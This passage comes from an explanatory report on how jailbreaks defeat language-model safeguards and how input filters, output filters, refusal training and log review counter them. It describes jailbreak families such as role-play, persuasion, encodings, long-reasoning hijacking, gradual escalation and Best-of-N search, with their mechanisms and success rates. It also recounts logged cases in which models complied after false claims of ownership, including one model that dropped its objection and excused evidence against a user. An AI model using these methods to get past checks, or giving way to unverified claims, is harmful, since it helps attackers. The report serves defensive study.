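# Jailbreaks and output filters: how red-team findings set the rules for deployed language models

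## What a jailbreak is and what stands between a user and a model's answer

A jailbreak, sometimes called a bypass, is a way of prompting a language model, the kind of AI system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, so that it gives help its developer meant it to refuse. The user typically wraps the forbidden request in additional text, which took very little skill in the first days of chatbots. CNAS's *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), an analysis from a Washington think tank, gives the example of "Do Anything Now", a prompt from the time of ChatGPT's launch that users could attach to almost any question to get an answer. Developers now use safeguards (or guardrails) that include training, automated filters, monitoring and rules about who may use what. They also pay or invite people to attack these safeguards to learn where they fail. The findings inform decisions about which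 models to release and which requests to block.

Suppose a bakery runs a chatbot and wants to keep its recipes secret. A customer asks for the sourdough recipe, and the chatbot refuses. If the customer then finds a roundabout wording that makes the chatbot give the recipe, that wording is a jailbreak. If the same wording also works for the bakery's other recipes, it is a universal jailbreak, meaning one technique that works across a wide range of forbidden requests.

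Sources differ on how wide a range of questions a jailbreak must work on to count as universal. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), a report from the company that makes Claude, describes a contest in which a universal jailbreak had to draw detailed answers to all ten forbidden questions. Davies (2025), in *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk on testing at the UK government's AI Security Institute, uses the term for a method that repeatedly draws out harmful and accurate information, rather than a single toxic remark. A technique that keeps working is a greater worry than one reply that gets past one safeguard, because serious misuse probably takes more than one answer. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), a safety report from the maker of ChatGPT, gives the company's working hypothesis that a would-be biological attacker would need repeated, tailored troubleshooting over many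 steps.

In a jailbreak, the user is the attacker and wants a forbidden answer. In a prompt injection, a third party plants instructions in material the model reads for the user, such as a web page or an e-mail, and the user is usually the victim.

Deciding what a model should refuse is harder than keeping recipes secret, because much dangerous knowledge is dual use: it helps both defenders and attackers, or both doctors and poisoners. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) gives the example of captopril, a drug for high blood pressure, which scientists developed by isolating the components of snake venom that make blood pressure crash. Developers therefore also consider uplift (or capability gain), which is how much more a person can do with the model's help than with existing tools. A jailbreak that gets the bakery's chatbot to reveal a recipe printed on every flour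 packet gives no uplift. Anthropic's draft scheme for rating jailbreaks makes the same point with Log4Shell, a software flaw from 2021. A jailbroken model that found the flaw in December 2021, before any other tool could, would have given an attacker a lot of uplift. Every scanner now detects the flaw, so the same output gives no uplift today.

### One request through a deployed system

Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes the usual arrangement as defence in depth, in which each safeguard is imperfect alone and the developer relies on the combination. To see how the layers fit together, suppose a programmer at a public library pastes in the code of the library's login page and asks whether it has security flaws. The request is most likely innocent, but somebody planning to break into the library's accounts would ask the same thing.

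The company first checks the user's account, using its history and perhaps some proof of identity, before it knows anything about the request. It can turn the user away or choose the rules that the later layers will apply. In June 2026, Anthropic released one underlying model as two products: Claude Fable 5, with strong safeguards, for the public, and Claude Mythos 5, with fewer, for a small group of trusted partners working on cyber defence. The choice of rules can decide the outcome almost by itself. In OpenAI's tests, GPT-6 Astra completed 2.4% of tasks that called for a proof-of-concept exploit (a working demonstration that a flaw is real) under ordinary safeguards, and 92% under Daybreak Blue, the company's access programme for vetted defenders. OpenAI gives accounts it rates as higher risk a version of the model that refuses more.

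The text of the library programmer's question then reaches an input filter. A filter, or classifier, is a separate automated system that checks requests, replies or both and decides whether to block them. The bakery, for example, might run a second program that stops any message containing quantities of flour. In OpenAI's system, a fast filter checks only whether the conversation touches on biology and chemistry or on cybersecurity. If it does, the conversation goes to a slower, more careful filter. An input filter runs before the model has answered, so it often has to act on the topic alone. It can also trigger measures other than blocking. Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025) describes adding instructions behind the scenes to steer the model's reply when a user seems to want spam or malware. Since 2026, the company has also sent blocked Fable 5 requests to a less capable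 model, which answers instead.

The library's programmer might well run into that fallback. Anthropic trains Fable 5's filters to distinguish four classes of cybersecurity request, from prohibited to benign. One class, low-risk dual use, includes finding flaws that other models can already find. Anthropic deliberately has the filters block a large share of this class, and it calls these blocked but probably harmless requests a safety margin. This margin causes false positives, which are harmless requests or replies that a filter blocks, as when the bakery's program cuts off a customer with an allergy who asks how much rye flour is in a loaf. Developers keep adjusting the boundary between what filters block and what they allow. For Fable 5.1, a successor with stronger cyber skills, Anthropic again chose a wide margin but reported fewer false positives than Fable 5 had at launch.

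If the request gets through, the model itself may still decline. In refusal training, the developer trains the model on examples of harmful requests paired with the responses it should give. The model works from the whole conversation and, unlike a filter, can give a safer answer than the one the user wanted. Anthropic worked with ThroughLine, a crisis-support organisation, on replies about self-harm, partly so that Claude would not simply shut such conversations down.

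An output filter then checks the answer, often while the model is still writing it. Astra runs an especially early version of this check for higher-risk uses. Its filters monitor the model's internal activations, the numerical signals inside it as it works. If these resemble those that precede harmful content, the system pauses the text on the user's screen while a separate check determines whether to resume or block it. Unlike an input filter, an output filter can assess the actual answer, but a reply can be misleading on its own. Anthropic describes a jailbreak that uses "food flavorings" as code for chemical reagents, so the answer seems to be about cooking to anyone who has not seen the question. The company's remedy is an exchange classifier, which evaluates the reply together with the conversation that led to it.

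The last layer is the review of logs, which happens after the programmer has the answer. It can't take the answer back, but it can find patterns across many conversations. A question about one library's login page means little, whereas forty such questions from one account, each about a different library, would interest an investigator. Anthropic summarizes individual conversations and analyses the summaries for each account, because some misuse looks acceptable one message at a time. Possible responses include warnings, closer monitoring, tighter blocking and bans.

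Real systems are less orderly than this sequence. OpenAI's filters scan prompts and replies in one process, and the results of log review are used in the account checks at the start. Separate filters also take time and computing power, so developers have a reason to rely on the model's own refusals as much as possible.

### Why refusal training alone was not enough

For some years, those refusals were most of a developer's defence. They are unreliable because a model learns them from examples of acceptable and unacceptable requests, which give it only an approximate boundary between the two. As CNAS explains, better data makes the boundary more accurate, but no model generalises perfectly, so it will treat some forbidden requests as allowed. An attacker looks for phrasings unlike anything in the training examples. A bakery chatbot that has learned to refuse every ordinary request for a recipe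 may still reveal it when asked in an odd way.

Developers measure the problem by red-teaming, which means authorised attempts to break a system to find its weaknesses before others do. The bakery, for example, might offer a few regulars free bread for every recipe they extract. Developers usually report an attack success rate, the share of attempts that a stated grader judges to have obtained the forbidden help. If the regulars make a hundred attempts and seven yield a real recipe, the rate is 7%.

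In early 2025, Anthropic reported testing Claude 3.5 Sonnet, with and without input and output filters, on 10,000 jailbreak prompts it had generated. With only the model's own training to stop them, 86% of the attacks succeeded. With the filters, 4.4% did. Anthropic had filled the set with the most effective attacks it knew of, so the 86% is not the share of all harmful requests that Claude would have answered, but it indicates that refusal training offered little protection against people who were trying to get around it. In a sample of 5,000 ordinary conversations, the filters raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points, a difference too small to be statistically significant.

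Even with a 4.4% success rate, attackers may get through, because they can try again. If each attempt had an independent 4.4% chance of success, the chance of at least one success in ten attempts would be 1 − (1 − 0.044)^10, or about 36%. Real attempts are not independent, because people learn from each failure, and a later prompt may be far better than the last or no better. An update to the *International AI Safety Report* (2025), an assessment by an international panel of experts, found that sophisticated attackers could get past safeguards about half the time with ten attempts.

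Filters are also trained by machine learning, and their boundaries are approximate too. Adding a filter helps to the extent that it catches jailbreaks the model misses. Suppose the model's refusals miss one jailbreak in ten and a filter also misses one in ten. If the misses are unrelated, one jailbreak in a hundred gets past both, but if the same strange phrasings defeat both, one in ten still gets through. For this reason, OpenAI trains Astra's refusals separately from its filters.

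Refusal training has improved since. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that Astra on its own refused 91.5% of requests in a set of cyber jailbreak tests, against 59% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Part of the gap may come from the tests, since OpenAI has attacker models write such prompts specifically to defeat earlier GPT models. Davies attributes such progress to deliberate investment rather than to gains in general ability, which explained only about a tenth of the variation in robustness in a public attack competition. His team had still broken every model it had tested by December 2025. Google's *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) likewise reports that training, the first line of defence, is not yet robust enough to prevent all misuse. It describes separate monitors as standard for the most advanced models.

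### Hosted models and open weights

Nearly all of these layers require the developer, or a company working with it, to control the computers that run the model. A model consists of weights, the numbers that turn an input into an output. When a company hosts a model, the weights stay on its servers and every request goes there, so the company can filter requests, log them and close a user's account. Some developers publish the weights instead. Anyone can then run the model on their own computer without installing the developer's filters, which are a separate program, and the developer receives no logs.

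Refusal training is retained in a model's weights when they are released, but it is easy to remove. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) explain in *International AI Safety Report 2026* that a user can undo it by training the model a little further on harmful examples. According to a summary of Davies's talk, open-weight models are fifteen times easier to compromise than closed ones. A company that hosts a model can fix a weakness for every user at once, but a developer that has released the weights can only offer an update and hope that people adopt it, since no one can recall the copies already in circulation.

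A company that hosts an open-weight model for its own customers can put filters around it, but those filters do not cover copies elsewhere, so developers of open models have reason to act before release. Bengio and colleagues report that removing harmful material from the training data resisted later tampering ten times more effectively than defences added after training, though it may also remove some useful knowledge from the model. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) calls for worst-case tests, including deliberate retraining. The problem is pressing because Bengio and colleagues estimated in February 2026 that the best open-weight models trailed the best closed ones by less than a year.

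### Which harms the safeguards are for

Most of what safeguards deal with is far from catastrophic. Anthropic's filters and policies cover spam, fraud, self-harm and election misinformation, and crisis counsellors, child-safety specialists and election researchers from outside the company help with these. Even in the most serious subjects, most blocked material can be harmless. Anthropic launched Fable 5 with almost all biology questions blocked. When it narrowed the filter in August 2026, biology-related fallbacks fell by about 85% in its tests, so most of what the original filter had caught was material the company was willing to allow, such as questions about symptoms and lab results.

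The strongest filters target a much smaller set of requests, those that could help someone make a biological or chemical weapon or carry out a serious cyberattack. National-security officials watch these risks closely. Anthropic cites a 2026 assessment by US intelligence agencies that several states probably maintain offensive biological and chemical weapons programmes. A report of a cyber jailbreak triggered the government action that took Fable 5 offline for part of June 2026.

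The difference in effort affects how long an attack takes. Davies's team needed about five hours to jailbreak one model on biological misuse, but about ten minutes for other harmful requests. A model can therefore look very robust in its developer's report even though people post toxic replies from it on social media soon after release.

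## The main families of jailbreak and the weakness each one uses

Most jailbreaks exploit one of two gaps that training leaves in a language model. *Jailbroken* (Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt, 2023) described both. Later work still starts from that account, including *From LLMs to MLLMs* (2024), a survey of attacks on models that read images, and *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026).

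The first gap, which Wei and colleagues call competing objectives, arises because a developer trains a model to continue text plausibly, follow instructions and refuse harmful requests. An attacker can write a prompt that sets these goals against each other. Suppose the bakery trained its chatbot to answer in whatever format a customer asks for and to keep recipes secret. If a customer asks for a recipe in a format that leaves no room for a refusal, the chatbot has to break one of the two rules.

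They call the second gap mismatched generalisation. A model learns its general abilities from a vast range of text and its refusals from a much smaller set of examples, so it can handle many kinds of input that its refusal training never covered. The bakery's chatbot, for example, may understand Welsh well even if its refusal training was only in English.

Wei and colleagues used the two ideas to build new attacks, and tried 30 methods on GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude v1.3. They took 32 harmful requests from the companies' own red-teaming, so the developers could already have trained against them. A single trick rarely worked on more than half of the requests. The best combinations worked on 94% for GPT-4 and 84% for Claude, and each request succeeded with at least one method.

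Attackers still usually combine techniques. In *AI Security Leaderboard*, a report from the research organisation FAR.AI, Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) collected 67 techniques from papers, code repositories and online forums. They reworded most of them because companies patch widely shared prompts, but the mechanism behind a prompt often still works. Twenty-three of the techniques can carry a forbidden request alone, 21 strengthen another technique, 17 disguise the text and 6 follow up on the model's first reply. In June and July 2026, the team tested 1,000 random combinations and 500 chosen by an experienced red-teamer on requests about weapons and cyberattacks. They counted a combination as universal if it worked on at least 75% of the 72 requests in one subject.

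The red-teamer's combinations included 385 universal jailbreaks for Grok 4.5 and 231 for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, but none for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol. The true counts may be higher, since the automated grader missed nearly a quarter of the successes that human checkers found. The test also used only fixed prompts, leaving out methods that adjust to the model's replies. For most of the families below, the test is the best available guide to whether they still work on flagship models, though it measures them mainly in combination.

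### Role-play and fiction

In a role-play jailbreak, the attacker gives the model a character or a story and asks for the forbidden answer as part of the fiction. The instruction to stay in character conflicts with the model's training to refuse. Users found this family before researchers did, and communities formed to share "Do Anything Now" prompts.

Wei and colleagues tested some of the most popular role-play jailbreaks. The most effective one worked on 97% of requests to GPT-3.5 Turbo, 75% to the newer GPT-4 and none to Claude v1.3. Anthropic had apparently trained Claude against harmful role-play in particular, but Claude also refused a harmless control question in the same fictional frames, so it seems to have learned to refuse the frame rather than the harmful content. Other methods still worked on Claude, so training against one family of jailbreaks had not protected it from the others.

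Role-play on its own was an old technique by 2026, but Timm and colleagues' collection still includes narrative and role-play framings. Their combinations show that these framings can help an attack succeed on less protected models. But a fictional frame does little to hide the answer. A sourdough recipe contains the same flour and water whether a chatbot or a fictional baker recites it, so a filter that checks the output can ignore the story.

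### Persuasion and false claims of authority

A persuasion attack uses appeals that work on people, such as claiming to be an expert or saying that everyone else does the same. It requires no fiction or technical skill. Jordan (2026), in *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models*, traces this research to Zeng and colleagues, who in 2024 rewrote harmful requests with forty persuasive techniques and got more of them answered.

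The largest experiments come from the Wharton School, where researchers worked with Robert Cialdini, the psychologist known for seven principles of influence. Meincke, Shapiro and colleagues reported in the preliminary study, *Call Me A Jerk*, that using these principles raised GPT-4o mini's compliance with objectionable requests from about 33% to 72%. The model was small and did no extended reasoning before answering, and one request only asked it to insult the user.

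Meincke, Shapiro and colleagues (2026), in *Persuading Large Language Models to Comply with Objectionable Requests*, therefore repeated the test on three reasoning models: Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5 mini and Gemini 3 Flash. Every request was for help making one of six regulated substances. For each of the seven principles, the researchers wrote one prompt that used it and a control prompt of similar length and tone that did not. They ran 500 conversations for every combination of model, substance, principle and prompt type, for a total of 126,000. Another language model graded the replies, and two human raters checked a sample of its grades.

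Persuasion raised compliance from 35.3% to 51.3% overall. The results for each principle pool all three models and all six substances:

| Principle | What the prompt appeals to | Control | With persuasion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commitment | Consistency with an earlier, easier answer | 47% | 83% |
| Unity | A shared identity, such as family | 23% | 45% |
| Social proof | What other people do | 57% | 76% |
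| Authority | The asker's expertise | 25% | 35% |
| Scarcity | Limited time | 54% | 63% |
| Liking | Praise | 19% | 26% |
| Reciprocity | A favour already done | 24% | 31% |

Compliance increased in all 21 pairings of model and principle, and 19 of the increases were statistically significant. In one test described by Penn Today, the university's news service, Claude Haiku 4.5's compliance rose from 6% to 66% when the person asking changed from a stranger to a sister.

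The size of the effect is harder to interpret. Compliance with the control prompts ranged from 19% to 57%, a wider spread than any single principle produced, so wording unrelated to persuasion also had a large effect. Meincke and colleagues warn against reading the table as a ranking. They also chose substances for which the models sometimes refused and sometimes complied. The experiment therefore measures how far persuasion moves a borderline decision, and doesn't show how often it would work on the most heavily guarded subjects.

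Jordan's own experiment suggests that it might not help much there. In the door-in-the-face technique, a person asks for too much, gets a refusal and then asks for less. Jordan tried this on nine models, using 60 questions that asked for an unflattering opinion about some class of institution. Claude Opus 5 answered 29.3% of the time when Jordan asked directly and 65.8% of the time after refusing a larger request. The technique lowered the rate for GPT-5.6 Sol from 58.8% to 43.3%, and for Gemini 3.1 Pro from 24.7% to 1.7%.

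The technique gave no model a significant gain on requests that six of the models had refused in public benchmarks. Most of these requests sought something usable, such as instructions or code. However, when Jordan rewrote 265 refused requests to ask for an explanation of the same topic, the models answered 263 of them. An attacker can therefore often get an explanation instead, but may gain little uplift from it.

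The reason persuasion works is uncertain. Meincke and colleagues think models most likely learn the pattern from human writing, in which people defer to experts and make exceptions for relatives. Such claims are difficult for developers to handle because many are sometimes true. A model cannot verify them from the text alone, so the account checks have to do it.

### Encodings, misspellings and other languages

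An attacker can also disguise the words of a request, for instance by misspelling them, writing them in code or translating them. This family is the clearest case of mismatched generalisation, because the model can process the disguised request but did not learn to refuse harmful requests in that form.

Wei and colleagues tried writing requests in Base64, a standard way of representing computer data as ordinary characters. This worked on 34% of requests for GPT-4 and 38% for Claude v1.3, but on only 3% for the weaker GPT-3.5 Turbo, which usually could not read the text. GPT-4's greater capability made it more vulnerable. The researchers concluded that safety mechanisms have to be as sophisticated as the model they protect. A filter, for example, has to be able to decode a message in order to judge it.

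Translating harmful requests into languages with relatively little training text once worked even better. *Low-Resource Languages Jailbreak GPT-4* (2023) reports that harmful requests succeeded less than 1% of the time in English but nearly half the time in Zulu or Scots Gaelic. Combining several such languages raised the rate to about 79%. None of the more widely written languages tested reached 15%.

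The problem has persisted since GPT-4. *Minionese* (Ifebi, Kong and Mehrotra, 2026) tested 18 languages and found that mixing languages or writing one in another's script still weakened refusals. In the models studied, harmful requests in less common languages produced internal signals that barely overlapped with those that set off a refusal, so the refusal mechanism was intact but was not triggered. A review, *LLM Safety Alignment in Low-Resource Languages* (2026), also finds greater vulnerability in these languages, although one of its most striking figures is still the 79% for GPT-4. In FAR.AI's test, disguises including encodings and translations failed to produce a universal jailbreak of Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, so the best-defended systems seem to have closed much of this gap.

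A model that is busy decoding a cipher has less capacity for the question and may answer it badly. This effect, called the jailbreak tax, gave defenders some comfort for a time. Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026) measured it at Anthropic in *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities*, using 28 jailbreaks, 19 of them based on ciphers. They gave the models multiple-choice science questions with and without each jailbreak. Claude Haiku 4.5 lost 33.1% of its score on average, while the much stronger Opus 4.6, with its reasoning set to the maximum, lost 7.7%. Role-play and similar methods only slightly reduced the scores of the models above Haiku.

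Jailbreaks still reduce performance on harder tasks. In a preliminary test on a task that required many actions in sequence, the performance of a version of Opus 4.6 without refusal training fell by 40% on average. Even so, Zhu and colleagues advise developers not to rely on this loss of performance when they argue that a model is safe to release.

### Long prompts and long reasoning

If a prompt contains several examples of a task, the model usually continues the pattern, which is useful for legitimate work such as sorting customer letters. An attacker can exploit this by filling the prompt with invented exchanges in which an assistant answers harmful questions, and putting the real question last. Jordan credits Anil and colleagues (2024) with showing that hundreds of such examples make a model more likely to comply with harmful requests. Defenders can use the same mechanism, since examples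 of refusals in the prompt make a model refuse more often.

Examples of this kind also greatly reduced the number of attempts other attacks needed. In *Best-of-N Jailbreaking* (Hughes, Price and colleagues, 2024), random rewording alone took about 6,000 attempts per request to reach a 74% success rate on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Adding a long list of examples cut that to 274. FAR.AI's 2026 test included only a short version, with a few invented exchanges, so its clean results for Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol do not show how those systems handle hundreds of exchanges.

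Reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer, have a related weakness. Zhao, Fu and colleagues (2025) found in *Chain-of-Thought Hijacking* that longer reasoning can make these models less safe. Many researchers had expected the opposite, because longer reasoning gives a model more room to consider whether to refuse. In a pilot test, the team gave 100 harmful requests to s1-32B, an open reasoning model. It complied with 27% when they cut its reasoning short, 51% at its natural length and 80% when the prompt encouraged it to reason for longer.

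The attack based on this result makes the model work through a long, harmless puzzle before it reaches the harmful request. On 100 requests from HarmBench, a standard test set, it succeeded 99% of the time against Gemini 2.5 Pro, 94% against OpenAI's o4-mini, 100% against Grok 3 Mini and 94% against Claude 4 Sonnet. The best of three earlier attacks on reasoning models succeeded only 22% of the time against Claude 4 Sonnet.

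To find out why, the researchers turned to open models, whose internal activations they could inspect. They first located a refusal direction in Qwen3-14B, a pattern of activity that accompanies refusals. Removing it raised compliance with harmful requests from 11% to 91%, and adding it lowered compliance with harmless requests from 94% to 1%, so the pattern controls refusal rather than merely accompanying it.

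Zhao and colleagues then lengthened the puzzle reasoning from about 1,000 to 47,000 tokens (words or pieces of words). The refusal signal weakened for harmful requests but hardly changed for harmless ones. The model's attention (the weight it gives to different parts of its input) also shifted from the harmful words to the puzzle. The researchers call this refusal dilution. They could not inspect the internals of the closed models, so refusal dilution remains a well-supported guess for those models.

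The attack also worked on GPT-5 mini, at 68% to 76% depending on the reasoning effort setting. That test used only 50 requests, so the range reflects a difference of four requests and is weak evidence about whether effort matters. Timm and colleagues, by contrast, report that higher reasoning settings generally make models harder to jailbreak, and the Wharton team saw models identify a user's flattery in their reasoning. These findings are compatible if reasoning about the request helps a model refuse, while reasoning about something else leaves less attention for the request. A filter that reads only the finished answer avoids the problem because the puzzle takes up none of its attention.

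### Gradual escalation and divided tasks

Other attacks spread the request over a conversation. The attacker starts with something harmless and asks for a little more at each turn, so each message looks like a small step from the last. *Speak Out of Turn* (2024), an early study, attributes the weakness partly to developers having trained refusals mostly on short, single-topic exchanges. Consistency also plays a part. The strongest result in the Wharton experiments, the rise from 47% to 83% under commitment, came from first getting the model to answer an easier question of the same kind.

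Escalation has remained more effective than most other families of jailbreak. According to Jordan, studies from 2024 and 2025 found average success rates of 84% to 94%. *Cisco Research Shows Frontier AI Models Failing Under Multi-Turn Attacks* (Bondarev, 2026) describes tests of 15 closed flagship models from five companies, in which escalating conversations got past safeguards up to 88% of the time. Because 88% is the highest rate, the most resistant models may have done far better.

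An early refusal seems to protect the rest of the conversation. Jordan cites red-teaming data in which attack success fell from 54.7% to 6.6% when the model's first reply was a refusal. Some of that difference may reflect which requests were easier to refuse. Either way, a safeguard has to check the whole conversation.

Splitting a task goes further because no part needs to look harmful. The simplest version breaks up sensitive words. In 2023, Wei and colleagues had GPT-4 choose which words to break up, and the attack worked on 34% of requests to GPT-4 and 59% of requests to Claude v1.3. A more serious version divides the work itself. An attacker might ask for one component of a program today and another tomorrow from a different account, then combine them.

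An attack success rate means little in that case, because each reply may be acceptable to the developer. Better refusals would not help much either, unless the developer also refused innocent people who ask for the same components, so the remaining option is to review logs.

### Opening words and altered images

Language models generate each word of an answer based on the words before it. A reply that begins with enthusiastic agreement seldom turns into a refusal, because that shift is rare in the model's training data. Wei and colleagues exploited this by instructing GPT-4 to begin with a phrase of agreement, which worked on 22% of requests. The rate fell to 6% when they replaced the phrase with a neutral greeting, so most of the effect came from the agreement. A companion attack that ruled out the usual wording of refusals worked on 25% of requests, and on none when the rules were reversed.

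Neither trick was strong alone, and the first already failed completely on Claude v1.3. Both are useful mainly in combination. But anyone who runs an open-weight model can write the opening of its reply directly instead of asking for it. A company that hosts a model can withhold that control, and its output filter can still stop a reply that starts badly.

Attackers can also use images to get around refusals that a model learned mostly from text. They might write the request in a picture, perhaps in odd colours or fonts. In 2024, Hughes and colleagues made thousands of such pictures for each request and eventually succeeded on 56% of requests for GPT-4o and 33% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Image attacks were consistently less effective than text attacks, which succeeded on 87% of requests for GPT-4o with the same number of attempts. Spoken attacks with altered speed, pitch or background noise succeeded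 on 59% to 87% of requests, depending on the model.

FAR.AI's 2026 collection also includes images of text, and Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol withstood those combinations as well. Timm and colleagues recommend extracting the words from the image and filtering them like any other text.

### Automated search

A person can write the prompts for all the families above by hand. In the last family, a computer generates prompts and keeps trying until one works. These attacks rely on gaps in the approximate boundary between what a model refuses and what it answers.

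One method calculates a string of characters that makes a model less likely to refuse a request it is added to. The calculation normally needs access to a model's internals, so attackers run it on an open model and then try the string on closed ones. Such strings don't change the question, and in Zhu and colleagues' tests they barely reduced the models' ability.

A second method uses one language model to attack another. *Large Reasoning Models Are Autonomous Jailbreak Agents* (2025) reports that off-the-shelf reasoning models could plan and carry out such attacks without human help, sometimes against models of the same generation. They mostly used familiar techniques, including gradual escalation and educational or hypothetical pretexts.

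Published attacks seem to go out of date quickly. *For Research Purpose Only* (2026) describes a test in which four established attacks all scored 0% on GPT-5.6 Sol over 50 requests. A newer attack that works in separate stages scored 36% to 38%, depending on the grader. It had scored considerably higher on earlier models, before its developers disclosed it to the companies. A model's resistance to last year's attacks is therefore weak evidence that it will resist next year's. Separately, attackers can run searches against the filters as well as the model.

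The simplest search is Best-of-N, which Hughes and colleagues introduced in December 2024. A program makes small random changes to a request, such as altering capital letters, sends it to the model, and repeats this until it gets a harmful reply. It is a black-box attack because the attacker needs to see only the replies. The researchers used 159 requests from HarmBench and checked by hand every reply that their grader marked as a success.

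A single unaltered request to Claude 3.5 Sonnet succeeded 0.6% of the time. When the attack tried up to 100 altered versions of each request, it succeeded on 41% of requests, and with up to 10,000 versions it succeeded on 78%. Against GPT-4o, it succeeded on 89% with up to 10,000 versions. Trying 100 versions of every request on GPT-4o cost only $9 and succeeded on about half of the requests.

If every request had been equally hard, 41% after 100 attempts would have implied practically 100% after 10,000. The actual figure was 78% because requests differ: the easy ones fall early and the hard ones hold out for much longer. Hughes and colleagues described the resulting curve with a power law,

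−log(ASR) = a × N^(−b),

where ASR is the attack success rate, N is the number of attempts, and a and b are constants that they fitted for each model. The left-hand side is zero when every attack succeeds, so b describes how fast the attacker approaches complete success. Claude's results at 100 and 10,000 attempts correspond to a b of about 0.28. At that value, ten times as many attempts cut −log(ASR) roughly in half. The formula then gives about 62% at 1,000 attempts and 88% at 100,000.

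Such a curve is useful because a developer can run a small test to forecast the result of a much larger one. Using only the first 1,000 attempts, the researchers predicted the final success rates with an average error of 4.6 percentage points, although they tended to underestimate the highest rates. *Escaping Alignment* (2026) disputes that the curve is a clean power law. Other researchers had reported an apparent acceleration at very large numbers of attempts, which the paper attributes to the limited size of the test sets. With the curve's shape in dispute, forecasts far beyond the data are risky.

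When Hughes and colleagues sent a successful prompt again, it worked only about 20% of the time, so the random changes do not work reliably by themselves. The attack succeeds because a model's answers vary from one attempt to the next, and altered wording makes them vary more. In an extreme case reported in *Depth, Not Breadth* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a defence on an older open model stopped 99.8% of individual attempts but still failed on 12 of 100 requests when the attacker had a hundred tries at each. Repeated attempts also make the attacker easier to notice, because few honest customers would send the bakery 10,000 scrambled versions of one question.

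### What attackers do in practice

Real attackers seem to need much less ingenuity than this. *Keep going bro, you've got this* (August 2026), from Cisco's security research group Talos, analyses prompt logs that criminals and other hackers had left exposed. The logs came from computers running AI coding tools such as Claude Code, Codex, Cursor and Gemini. The hackers had all levels of skill and mostly used closed models, according to Axios' *Hackers' AI chat logs reveal evolving tactics* (2026).

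Talos found that attackers usually just claimed to have permission, often by saying that the equipment was theirs, and the model complied without proof. It found no sophisticated encoding or elaborate tricks. Others described their work as a security competition or a bug bounty, a programme in which a company pays people to report flaws. Some divided risky work among several sessions and files, or wrote standing approvals into the files that a coding tool reads before it starts. One group built a platform that described every step in neutral verbs, so that the steps did not reveal their overall purpose to the models carrying them out.

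In one case, the operator of a bulk-mail scheme asked an AI model whether his plan was legal. The model objected that the recipients had never signed up and that the messages came close to phishing. He replied that the recipients were former users of his own site. Based only on this unverified claim, the model reversed its assessment and supplied an innocent explanation for evidence that suggested otherwise.

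Another man wanted software for flooding websites with traffic. He said he was testing the defences of his home network, but he appeared to control nearly 2,000 Android televisions. The model began to resist as his purpose became clearer, and kept resisting, but it had already built the basic tool. A third attacker met a refusal and switched to a model without safeguards, which complied.

Cisco Talos gives no success rates, and its logs come from people who carelessly left them exposed, so we can't tell from them how often such claims fail. Still, the logs seem hard to reconcile with FAR.AI's results, in which 1,500 combinations of far more elaborate techniques produced no universal jailbreak of the two strongest systems.

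The main reason is probably the kind of request. FAR.AI's researchers wrote half of their requests so that no innocent purpose could plausibly explain them, and stated the harmful purpose openly in the rest. The hackers in Talos's logs asked for things a network's owner might legitimately want, such as a scan for weaknesses or a test under heavy traffic. For such dual-use requests, a false claim of ownership can be enough to jailbreak a model, and stricter refusals would also block real owners.

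Each family therefore needs a different layer of defence. The last column of the table is a judgement based on how each weakness works and on Timm and colleagues' recommendations, because a measured ranking would require testing every family against every layer.

| Family | Weakness used | Layer best placed to catch it |
|---|---|---|
| Role-play and fiction | Staying in character competes with refusing | Output filter, since the story does not change the information in the answer |
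| Persuasion and false authority | The model responds to social cues and cannot verify claims | Account checks, including proof of identity or ownership |
| Encodings, misspellings and other languages | Refusal training covers fewer forms of text than general training | Filters that can decode the text, or monitoring of the model's internal activations |
| Long prompts full of examples | The model continues the pattern in its prompt | Input filter that reads the entire prompt |
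| Long harmless reasoning | The refusal signal weakens as the reasoning grows | Output filter, with monitoring of the reasoning |
| Gradual escalation | Refusal training covers long conversations poorly | Exchange classifier that reads the whole conversation |
| Splitting a task | No single part looks harmful | Log review across conversations and accounts |
| Starting the model's answer | A reply that begins with agreement tends to continue | Output filter that runs while the model writes |
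| Altered images | Refusals learned from text carry over poorly to pictures | Input filter that extracts the words from the image |
| Automated search | The boundary of refusal has gaps, and answers vary between attempts | Log review that detects repeated attempts, with limits on the account |

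## How input and output filters work

A filter scores how likely a text is to be harmful, and the system blocks the text if the score passes a threshold the developer chose. The filter has to run on every exchange, and nearly all exchanges are harmless, so much of the engineering goes into making it use little compute and keeping false positives rare.

The earliest filters were keyword lists, which block some harmless messages and miss some forbidden ones. If a bakery's chatbot blocks messages containing "flour", it turns away a customer asking about an allergy but lets through anyone who writes "fl0ur". Such lists were largely replaced by trained classifiers, which take account of the surrounding words. OpenAI described its moderation classifier in 2022. Meta's Llama Guard followed in 2023 and is itself a language model, trained to sort requests and replies by type of risk. Google later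 made ShieldGemma by training its small open model Gemma 2 for the same work. *STACK* (McKenzie, Hollinsworth and colleagues, 2025) tested several open filters around an open chatbot model, and many did very poorly even against simple attacks. ShieldGemma was the most effective of them overall, but plain Gemma 2 did better when its prompt included a few worked examples.

Llama Guard and ShieldGemma remain available in 2026. An operator can also turn a general-purpose model into a filter by giving it a written policy to apply. Alfano, Stein and colleagues (2026), in *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse*, did this with three Chinese models, Kimi K3, GLM-5.3 Flash and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. But checking every exchange with a model as capable as the one it guards could double the cost of the service, according to *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*.

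### Training a filter from written rules

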